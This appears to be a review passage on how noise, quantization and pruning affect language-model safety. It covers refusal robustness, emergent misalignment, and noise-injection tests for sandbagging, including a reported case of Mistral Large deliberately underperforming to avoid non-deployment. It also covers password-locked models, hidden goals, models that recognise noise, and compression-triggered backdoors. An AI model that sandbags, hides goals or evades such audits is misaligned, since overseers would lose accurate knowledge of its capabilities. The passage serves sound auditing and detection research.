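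The kind of damage affects how often a model gives harmful answers, even when general ability is equal. Quantizing the weights, the weakest weight noise and the weakest activation noise all left general accuracy at about 65%, but quantization raised the rate of harmful answers by about 10 percentage points on every measure, while the two kinds of noise raised it by only 3 or 4. Perplexity was also misleading. It was 13.9 both under medium weight noise and with 4-bit weights and activations, but Llama Guard flagged 15% of the answers under the noise and 37% under quantization.

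Under the strongest activation noise, Llama Guard's rate jumped to 63%, while the HarmBench classifier's fell slightly. One likely reason for the difference is that a badly damaged model may stop refusing without being able to write a useful harmful answer, and the HarmBench classifier is designed to detect answers that carry out the request. Auditors should therefore decide in advance whether they are testing for refusal or for usable help.

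### Making refusal more tolerant

Liu and colleagues tried to make refusal more robust by adding a short second stage after 100 steps of ordinary safety training. At each step, they perturb the weights by a random amount βv, measure the loss f on both sides, and estimate the slope as

[(f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)) / (2β)] × v

They then moved the weights down this slope. If the loss is 2.0 on one side and 1.6 on the other, the weights move toward the side with 1.6. Because the method uses only losses at perturbed weights, it lowers the average loss in the region around the current weights. They applied the method to the layers where damage weakened refusal most.

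With 4-bit weights and activations, Llama Guard's rate of harmful answers fell from 37.0% to 25.0% after the ordinary safety training, then to 17.7% after the second stage. Under the strongest weight noise, it fell from 22.3% to 10.7% and then to 9.7%. Most of the improvement came from additional ordinary safety training, although the second stage added only about 13% to the training time.

Chen and colleagues took another approach, training a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights from scratch and adding fresh Gaussian noise to the weights at every step. The model learned more slowly at first, but it ended up with larger basins and lost less performance when they later fine-tuned it. Because the model was so small, this is weak evidence about refusal in large chat models.

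Developers can also choose fine-tuning data that does less damage to refusal. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned models on 3,000 harmless examples and measured VISAGE along 100 random directions before and after. They compared examples chosen at random, examples with the largest gradients (which change the weights most), and examples with gradients near the median.

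| Qwen2.5-7B | VISAGE | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| before fine-tuning | 78.5 | 2.1% |
| examples near the median gradient | 65.5 | 5.8% |
| random examples | 57.0 | 12.7% |
| examples with the largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% |

Fine-tuning on random examples lowered VISAGE by 21.5 points, while the compliance rate of the unperturbed model rose by only 10.6. Fine-tuning therefore weakened refusal more in nearby perturbed models than in the model itself, and an ordinary test of refusal would have missed part of the loss. The examples with the largest gradients often called for very short answers, whereas the chat model normally writes longer ones. Bach and colleagues found the same order in Llama-3.1-8B. Examples with the smallest gradients preserved refusal best, though the model learned the new task slightly less well.

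### Broad misalignment can be the more stable behavior

*Emergent misalignment*, unlike refusal, is a behavior developers don't want. It occurs when a model fine-tuned on bad examples from one narrow field, such as medicine, begins to misbehave in unrelated conversations too. In a 2025 forum post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner and Soligo compared this broad misbehavior with a version confined to the original field.

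A model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Turner and Soligo got a narrow version by also penalizing any change in the model's behavior outside medicine. That version gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. For both versions, they trained only a small addition to the model, either a fixed vector added to its activations or a *LoRA adapter*, a compact set of extra weights.

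They then damaged these additions by mixing in noise:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) × x + ε × y

Here x is the trained addition and y is random noise at right angles to it. At ε = 0.6, x becomes 0.8x + 0.6y, so if y is as long as x, the length stays the same and only the direction changes. In all three set-ups compared, the loss on the bad medical advice rose faster with increasing noise in the narrow version than in the broad one. The broad version also fitted the advice better with smaller weights. When training continued without the penalty, the narrow version became broadly misaligned.

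Comments under the post suggest that the broad version fits better because a model that misbehaves only in medicine must both recognize a medical question and give bad advice, while a broadly misaligned model can skip the first step. The same reasoning might explain the difference under noise, since a behavior that needs several parts to survive is easier to break, as in the earlier worked example of redundancy. Broad misalignment, though worse, would then tolerate more damage because it is simpler.

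The experiment measured only how well the bad medical advice survived, not whether the model still misbehaved in other conversations. It also added noise only to the model's new parts.

Other work also suggests that training easily reaches the broad solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for alternatives, but found no strong run that fit the narrow data equally well while misbehaving less broadly. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that models stay harmful when their weights lie between those of two models misaligned on different tasks. The direction from one misaligned model to another is a special one, though, so this result is only indirect evidence about random noise.

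Unwanted behavior can also be brittle. *Jailbreaks* are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and Peng and colleagues found that existing jailbreaks often stopped working after slight changes to the model's weights. An attacker could avoid this by designing prompts that work on several slightly altered copies of the model.

Targeted damage can also reduce harmful answers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed at most about 0.001% of the weights from several chat models. The models then gave far fewer harmful answers, even under strong jailbreaks. They kept most of their general ability but refused more harmless requests. Removing a similar set of random weights did not have this effect. The damaged models could still explain why a request was harmful, and fine-tuning them on harmful examples largely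 restored the harmful answers.

Emergent misalignment showed a similar pattern. Removing a small set of weights before narrow fine-tuning reduced the broad misbehavior that followed, while the model still learned the narrow behavior. Removing random weights did not reduce the broad misbehavior. This experiment tested whether misalignment could develop without those weights, so it doesn't measure how much damage an already misaligned model would tolerate.

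Damage tolerance doesn't indicate whether a behavior is desirable. Refusal and harmful compliance can both withstand random weight changes yet depend on a few weights, and broad misalignment can tolerate more noise than a less harmful narrow version. An auditor who assumed that fragile behaviors are bad could suspect the model's safeguards.

Tolerance to noise is also different from tolerance to further training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and later risky training didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky training could misalign the model again. They tested only one model, but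 the change shows that such results can depend heavily on a superficial feature of the training data.

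## When damage brings out a concealed behavior

Damage usually lowers a model's scores, but it could raise them if the model is hiding an ability. *Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. Developers and governments use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so developers could release a sandbagging model with too few safeguards.

Noise tests for sandbagging work only if the concealment is more fragile than the ability it conceals. Suppose a model can answer 80% of questions correctly but gets only 20% right when it sandbags. If noise leaves a share a of its ability intact, and the concealment still works on a share s of the questions, then

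score = a × [s × 20% + (1 − s) × 80%]

If noise preserves 90% of the model's ability but only 25% of its sandbagging (a = 0.9, s = 0.25), the score rises to 58.5%, nearly three times the original. If the ability is more fragile than the sandbagging (a = 0.5, s = 0.9), the score falls to 13%. If they are equally fragile (a = s), the score never exceeds 27%. The test could therefore miss sandbagging on difficult tasks, where even a little noise ruins the ability.

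### Weight noise and the improvement ratio

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested the idea in four steps:

1. Measure the model's score b on a benchmark without noise.
2. Add weight noise with standard deviation σ, and measure the score again.
3. Repeat for every σ up to 0.01, in steps of 0.0001. Beyond that, the models became incoherent.
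4. Repeat the whole sweep with five random seeds, and find the best score m.

The *improvement ratio* is m / b. For example, a rise from 40% to 60% gives a ratio of 1.5. Each test takes about 500 runs of the benchmark.

The experiments induced sandbagging in three ways. Some models had a prompt telling them to answer incorrectly. Others were *password-locked*, meaning developers had fine-tuned them to act like a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. In the third setting, a model had an incentive to do badly but no instruction to. The table gives some of the results. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

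| Model and test | Cause of sandbagging | Ratio without sandbagging | Ratio with sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, WMDP | prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | prompt | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | prompt | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | prompt | 1.03 | 1.56 |
| Mistral-7B, WMDP | password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, GSM8K | password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
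| Mistral Large, GSM8K | incentive | 1.08 | 1.52 |

Across all eight models, the ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 without sandbagging and from 1.18 to 10.29 with it. A simple classifier that used only this ratio was right 96% of the time on models left out of its training data.

The Mistral Large experiment is the most realistic. The model was instructed to do its best, but the files it had to read included a developer's warning that models that did too well at mathematics would not be deployed. It then solved only 66.6% of 30 problems and mentioned the risk to its deployment in its written reasoning. Two of the noisy versions solved all 30 and didn't mention the warning. If the noisy versions still had a two-in-three chance of solving each problem, the probability of at least one perfect score in 500 runs would be about 0.3%.

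The noise may have disrupted the model's reasoning about deployment or merely made the warning less likely to affect its answer. The sandbagging-prompt results are similarly ambiguous, because a damaged model may just follow instructions less well. Results from the password-locked models are better evidence that noise can break concealment stored in the weights.

### Guessing and lucky runs

Some of the largest ratios could come partly from guessing. A model that follows an instruction to answer incorrectly can score far below chance. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 means its score without noise was below 10%, since no score can exceed 100%. If noise had only made it choose at random among four options, its score would have risen to about 25%. On WMDP, noise could also raise the score by weakening refusal. The GSM8K results, with ratios between 1.5 and 5, are more convincing because guessing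 almost never produces the right number.

Taking the best of many runs also pushes the ratio above 1, even when noise has no effect on average. Suppose a model's scores vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of 500 independent runs would be about 66%, a ratio of 1.10. If the scores varied by the same amount around 20%, the ratio would be 1.30. A model that really is bad at a task could therefore look as if it were sandbagging.

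Tice and colleagues think the rises are large enough to detect sandbagging without an honest model for comparison. That is plausible for a ratio of 3 or 5, but much less so for 1.18.

### The UK auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., December 2025) describes a harder test, run by the UK AI Security Institute with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team built five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging.

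The red team fine-tuned two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Without a password, both models imitated a much smaller Llama model, so their mistakes looked like those of an honest, weaker model. Cedar imitated the smaller model on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking exercises that required software tools. To prove that a model was hiding an ability, the red team had to show that the password raised its score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test.

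The other three models were harmless. The red team gave two of them odd behaviors, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. The third was the small Llama model with added layers that did nothing.

The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, and it was confident that only Cedar should be deployed. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models, it had two right.

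The blue team didn't try noise during the game. Researchers tested it on Cedar and Oak afterwards, when they knew which models were sandbagging. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. In models prompted to sandbag, the ratio was typically about 2.

The difference between 1.094 and 1.038 was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the results varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.116 and 0.076. If both sets of ratios follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen sandbagging result is higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one only about 66% of the time. A ratio of 1.094 would also have fallen within the range that Tice and colleagues found for models that weren't sandbagging.

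The ratios were low partly because the two models had less concealed ability. The table shows what each ratio would have been if noise had restored the full score that the password unlocked. The last column gives the score after training on a single correct answer from the same test.

| Model and task | Score without password | Score with password | Ratio if fully restored | Score after training on one answer |
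|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, general reasoning | 75% | 90% | 1.20 | 92% |
| Cedar, expert science questions | 37% | 45% | 1.22 | 54% |
| Cedar, hacking exercises | 31% | 58% | 1.87 | 59% |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 1.63 | 100% |
| Oak, hacking exercises | 28% | 41% | 1.46 | 64% |

On the first two tasks, noise raised Cedar's score by a factor of up to 1.25, about as much as the password did. A small ratio can therefore mean that noise worked well but there was little lost performance to recover. This doesn't explain the low average, though, because full recovery on these five tasks would have given an average ratio of about 1.48.

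Noise also improved models that were not sandbagging, which is the more serious problem. Oak scored 80% on general reasoning with or without its password, 8 points below the original Llama model, probably because fine-tuning had harmed it slightly. Noise raised this score too. Taylor and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between each improvement ratio and how far the model's score was below the original model's. The trend was similar whether or not the models had their passwords.

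Adding noise can show that a model is capable of more, but not why it underperformed. If harmless underperformance is much more common than sandbagging, most high ratios will be false alarms. Taylor and colleagues tested noise only on Cedar and Oak, so the false-alarm rate for the three harmless models is unknown.

Training on one correct answer fully restored the hidden abilities, but it could also improve models that weren't sandbagging, raising one such model's score on the expert science questions from 55% to 65%. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. An auditor who only wants to know how capable a model is has little need to know whether it underperformed deliberately. Unlike adding noise, which requires only a way to score the answers, training requires a correct example. But adding noise takes many runs, which use a lot of compute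 when each task involves a long series of actions.

### Secrets and hidden goals

Adding noise to bring out hidden behavior is also called *fuzzing*, after a software-testing method that tries many unusual inputs. Researchers can use it on neural networks to look for secrets as well as hidden abilities.

In one experiment, a researcher gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a set of solved problems with a small square beside each correct answer, then a new problem with the square beside a wrong answer. The model usually chose that answer but rarely mentioned the square when asked why. Adding random noise to the activations a quarter of the way through the network made it mention the square more often. The noisy model never mentioned squares when the prompt contained none, so these mentions were not just random words.

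Noise also helped when the prompt told the model to answer arithmetic questions like a toddler who always makes mistakes. The improvement was only moderate if the model could reason in writing before answering.

Fuzzing was much less effective on a password-locked model tested on 32 mathematics problems. It brought no improvement when the model always chose its most likely next token, and even the best of 100 noise vectors brought only a small gain when the model chose tokens at random according to their probabilities. In a similar model, another researcher raised accuracy from 3% to 23% by searching for an effective vector instead of drawing one at random, so the ability was evidently accessible even though random noise rarely brought it out.

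The results for hidden goals are also modest. One team asked a model that had been deliberately trained to have a hidden goal what might explain its odd behavior. The model revealed the goal in 0.1–0.2% of its answers without noise and in about 0.7% at the best noise strength. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one revealing answer, an auditor would need about 430 answers with noise and between 1,500 and 3,000 without it. The auditor would also have to recognize the true goal among hundreds of false or meaningless explanations.

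The researchers warned against generalizing from this result, mainly because the model had been specifically trained not to reveal the goal. The model may have learned to avoid the subject without reasoning about whether to keep a secret. Noise might leave such an automatic response intact but disrupt a plan that takes several steps of reasoning. The researchers also tested only one kind of noise, adding the same random vector to the middle layers at every token.

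The same thing could explain the weak effect on Cedar and Oak, which the red team trained to imitate a weaker model directly. But it can't be the whole explanation, because noise worked well on the two password-locked models that Tice and colleagues tested.

### Models that recognize noise

A damage test is less reliable if the model can recognize it and change its behavior. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*, tested for recognition in four models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They showed each model two sentences, disturbed its activations on one of them with either Gaussian noise or random zeroing (dropout), and asked which sentence was affected.

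When the noise was strong enough, all four models identified the disturbed sentence at least about 80% of the time, and the two Qwen models reached 100%. To rule out the possibility that the noise simply made the models choose the disturbed sentence whatever the question, the researchers asked easy questions about the content, such as which sentence was about animals. The models still answered more than 95% of these questions correctly over a range of noise strengths at which they could detect the disturbance.

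Naming the type of disturbance was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B showed signs of doing so without examples, and it strongly tended to answer "dropout". As the disturbance grew stronger, its accuracy rose from 96.2% to 99.2% when the correct answer was dropout, but only from 4.3% to 15.5% when it was noise. Its average accuracy at the highest strengths was about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the options were called "masking" and "jitter" instead, it had almost no initial bias and correctly identified noise up to 89.6% of the time. Unrelated pairs of words, such as "rotation" and "permutation", did not show this pattern.

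These results raise the possibility that a model could detect a noise test and keep sandbagging, or behave well only while the noise is present, but they don't show that any model does this. Fornasiere and colleagues asked models directly about the disturbance and gave them an undisturbed sentence for comparison. The sandbagging tests add noise to the weights, which affects how the model processes the whole text and leaves no undisturbed part for comparison. A model would also have to notice the noise without being asked and connect it with being tested.

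### Unlearned text that returns

Quantization can also reveal behavior that training has hidden. As described earlier, models that had supposedly unlearned certain material recovered much of it when Zhang and colleagues stored the models' weights in 4 bits. The comparison with a model that had never trained on the material is evidence that unlearning had suppressed it rather than removed it.

One experiment used passages from the Harry Potter novels. The table shows how closely each model's continuations matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100. The unlearning methods included gradient ascent and *negative preference optimization*, which treats the text as an answer to avoid. Most versions add a constraint that preserves the model's other knowledge.

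| Model | Full precision | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| trained on the novels | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| gradient ascent, constrained to keep its other predictions similar | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| negative preference optimization, with continued training on other text | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| gradient ascent, with continued training on other text | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| gradient ascent, no constraint | 0.0 | 0.0 |

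Rounding weights can't add the text of a novel to a model, and it didn't help the retrained model reproduce the text, so the passages must still have been in the unlearned models' weights. At full precision, the third model in the table appeared never to have been trained on the novels, but its weights still contained most of the text it had memorized.

If a model recovers no text after quantization, that doesn't prove the unlearning worked. The last model in the table recovered nothing, but it also scored zero on material it was supposed to remember, because the unlearning had destroyed its general usefulness. A model could still hold text that quantization doesn't bring out but other damage, different prompts or further training would.

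With 8-bit weights, the unlearned models behaved much as they did at full precision, which fits the rounding explanation given earlier.

This explanation may be incomplete. Suppose unlearning raises every weight by 0.001 and the rounding step is 0.1. If the weights are spread evenly between grid points, about 1% of them cross a rounding boundary and jump by 0.1, so the average change is still 0.001. Quantization also gives every weight a rounding error that is usually much larger than 0.001. This error could therefore cause part of the recovery by disrupting the suppression, as noise might. Adding random noise the size of the rounding error to the unlearned models would help distinguish the two explanations.

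Larger weight changes made unlearning more robust. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate but changed only the parts of the model most relevant to the novels. For the third model in the table, this lowered the 4-bit score from 75.6 to 16.4. But another model lost nearly all its ability on separate tests of factual knowledge and truthfulness. The method was also very sensitive to its settings. *KUDA* (2026) describes a later method that largely resisted recovery at both 8 and 4 bits, though 4-bit storage somewhat reduced the models' general usefulness.

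Unlearning that only suppresses knowledge can resemble sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that developers who try to remove dangerous abilities this way could accidentally cause a model to hide them.

### How much compression is safe

Someone can also build a model that misbehaves only after compression. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, calculate the smallest weight change that can alter a network's answer to a given input. Compression that changes the weights by less than this can't activate the hidden behavior on that input.

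The calculation starts from the *margin* γ, the gap between the score of the correct answer and the next highest score. Let ‖Δθ‖ be the length of the weight change and L the most that the list of scores can move per unit of weight change. A change that alters the answer must satisfy

γ ≤ √2 × L × ‖Δθ‖

The factor √2 appears because the margin is the difference between two scores. If the pair of scores moves a Euclidean distance of 1, the margin shrinks most when the top score falls by 1/√2 and the second rises by 1/√2, which reduces the margin by √2. Rearranging the formula gives a threshold of γ / (√2 × L), and no weight change shorter than this can alter the answer.

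Evans and Tanner applied this to one image in a ResNet-18 classifier built to misbehave after pruning. The original margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, so the threshold was about 0.0032.

| Weights pruned | Most that the margin could fall | Actual margin after pruning | Did the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.61 | 2.55 | no |
| 11% | 5.40 | 2.55 | no |
| 12% | 10.76 | 2.55 | no |
| 16% | 57.77 | 1.23 | no |
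| 17% | 72.87 | −2.83 | yes |

At 10% pruning, the margin can't fall far enough to change the answer. The formula allows a change from 11% upward, but none occurred until 17%. The formula is cautious because it assumes that pruning moves the weights in the worst possible direction. At 17%, the formula allowed the margin to fall by about 73, but it actually fell by 5.4.

The guarantee also depends on L, which Evans and Tanner estimated from the network's sensitivity at its original weights. If the network becomes more sensitive as the weights change, the true threshold is lower than the estimate. The threshold applies to only one input, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate the margin on a triggered input. A safe result on ordinary inputs therefore doesn't rule out hidden behavior on others.

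For a change to only one layer, Evans and Tanner give an exact formula. Let z be the activations entering the layer and u the change needed in its output to produce the new answer. For a single input, the smallest weight change is

ΔW = uzᵀ / ‖z‖²

and its length is ‖u‖ / ‖z‖. If z = (3, 4) and the output of one unit must rise by 1, the smallest change to the unit's weights is (0.12, 0.16), which has length 0.2. Any part of a weight change at right angles to z has no effect on this input, so it only makes the change longer.

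The formula applies only if the later layers can be inverted, at least locally, because it traces the desired answer back to a value of u. Evans and Tanner checked it in a small five-layer network that meets this condition. The minimum weight change ranged from 0.104 to 0.421 across layers. Whenever training a single layer changed the answer, the weight change was larger than that layer's minimum.

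Language models don't meet the condition exactly, so Evans and Tanner used an approximation for Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft. They considered compression that splits a weight matrix into 2,560 components and keeps only the largest ones. Using the approximation, they estimated that keeping about 1,900 components would leave the answers unchanged on the inputs they examined. The more cautious general formula required about 2,100. They treat the lower figure as an estimate of the model's sensitivity, not a guarantee.
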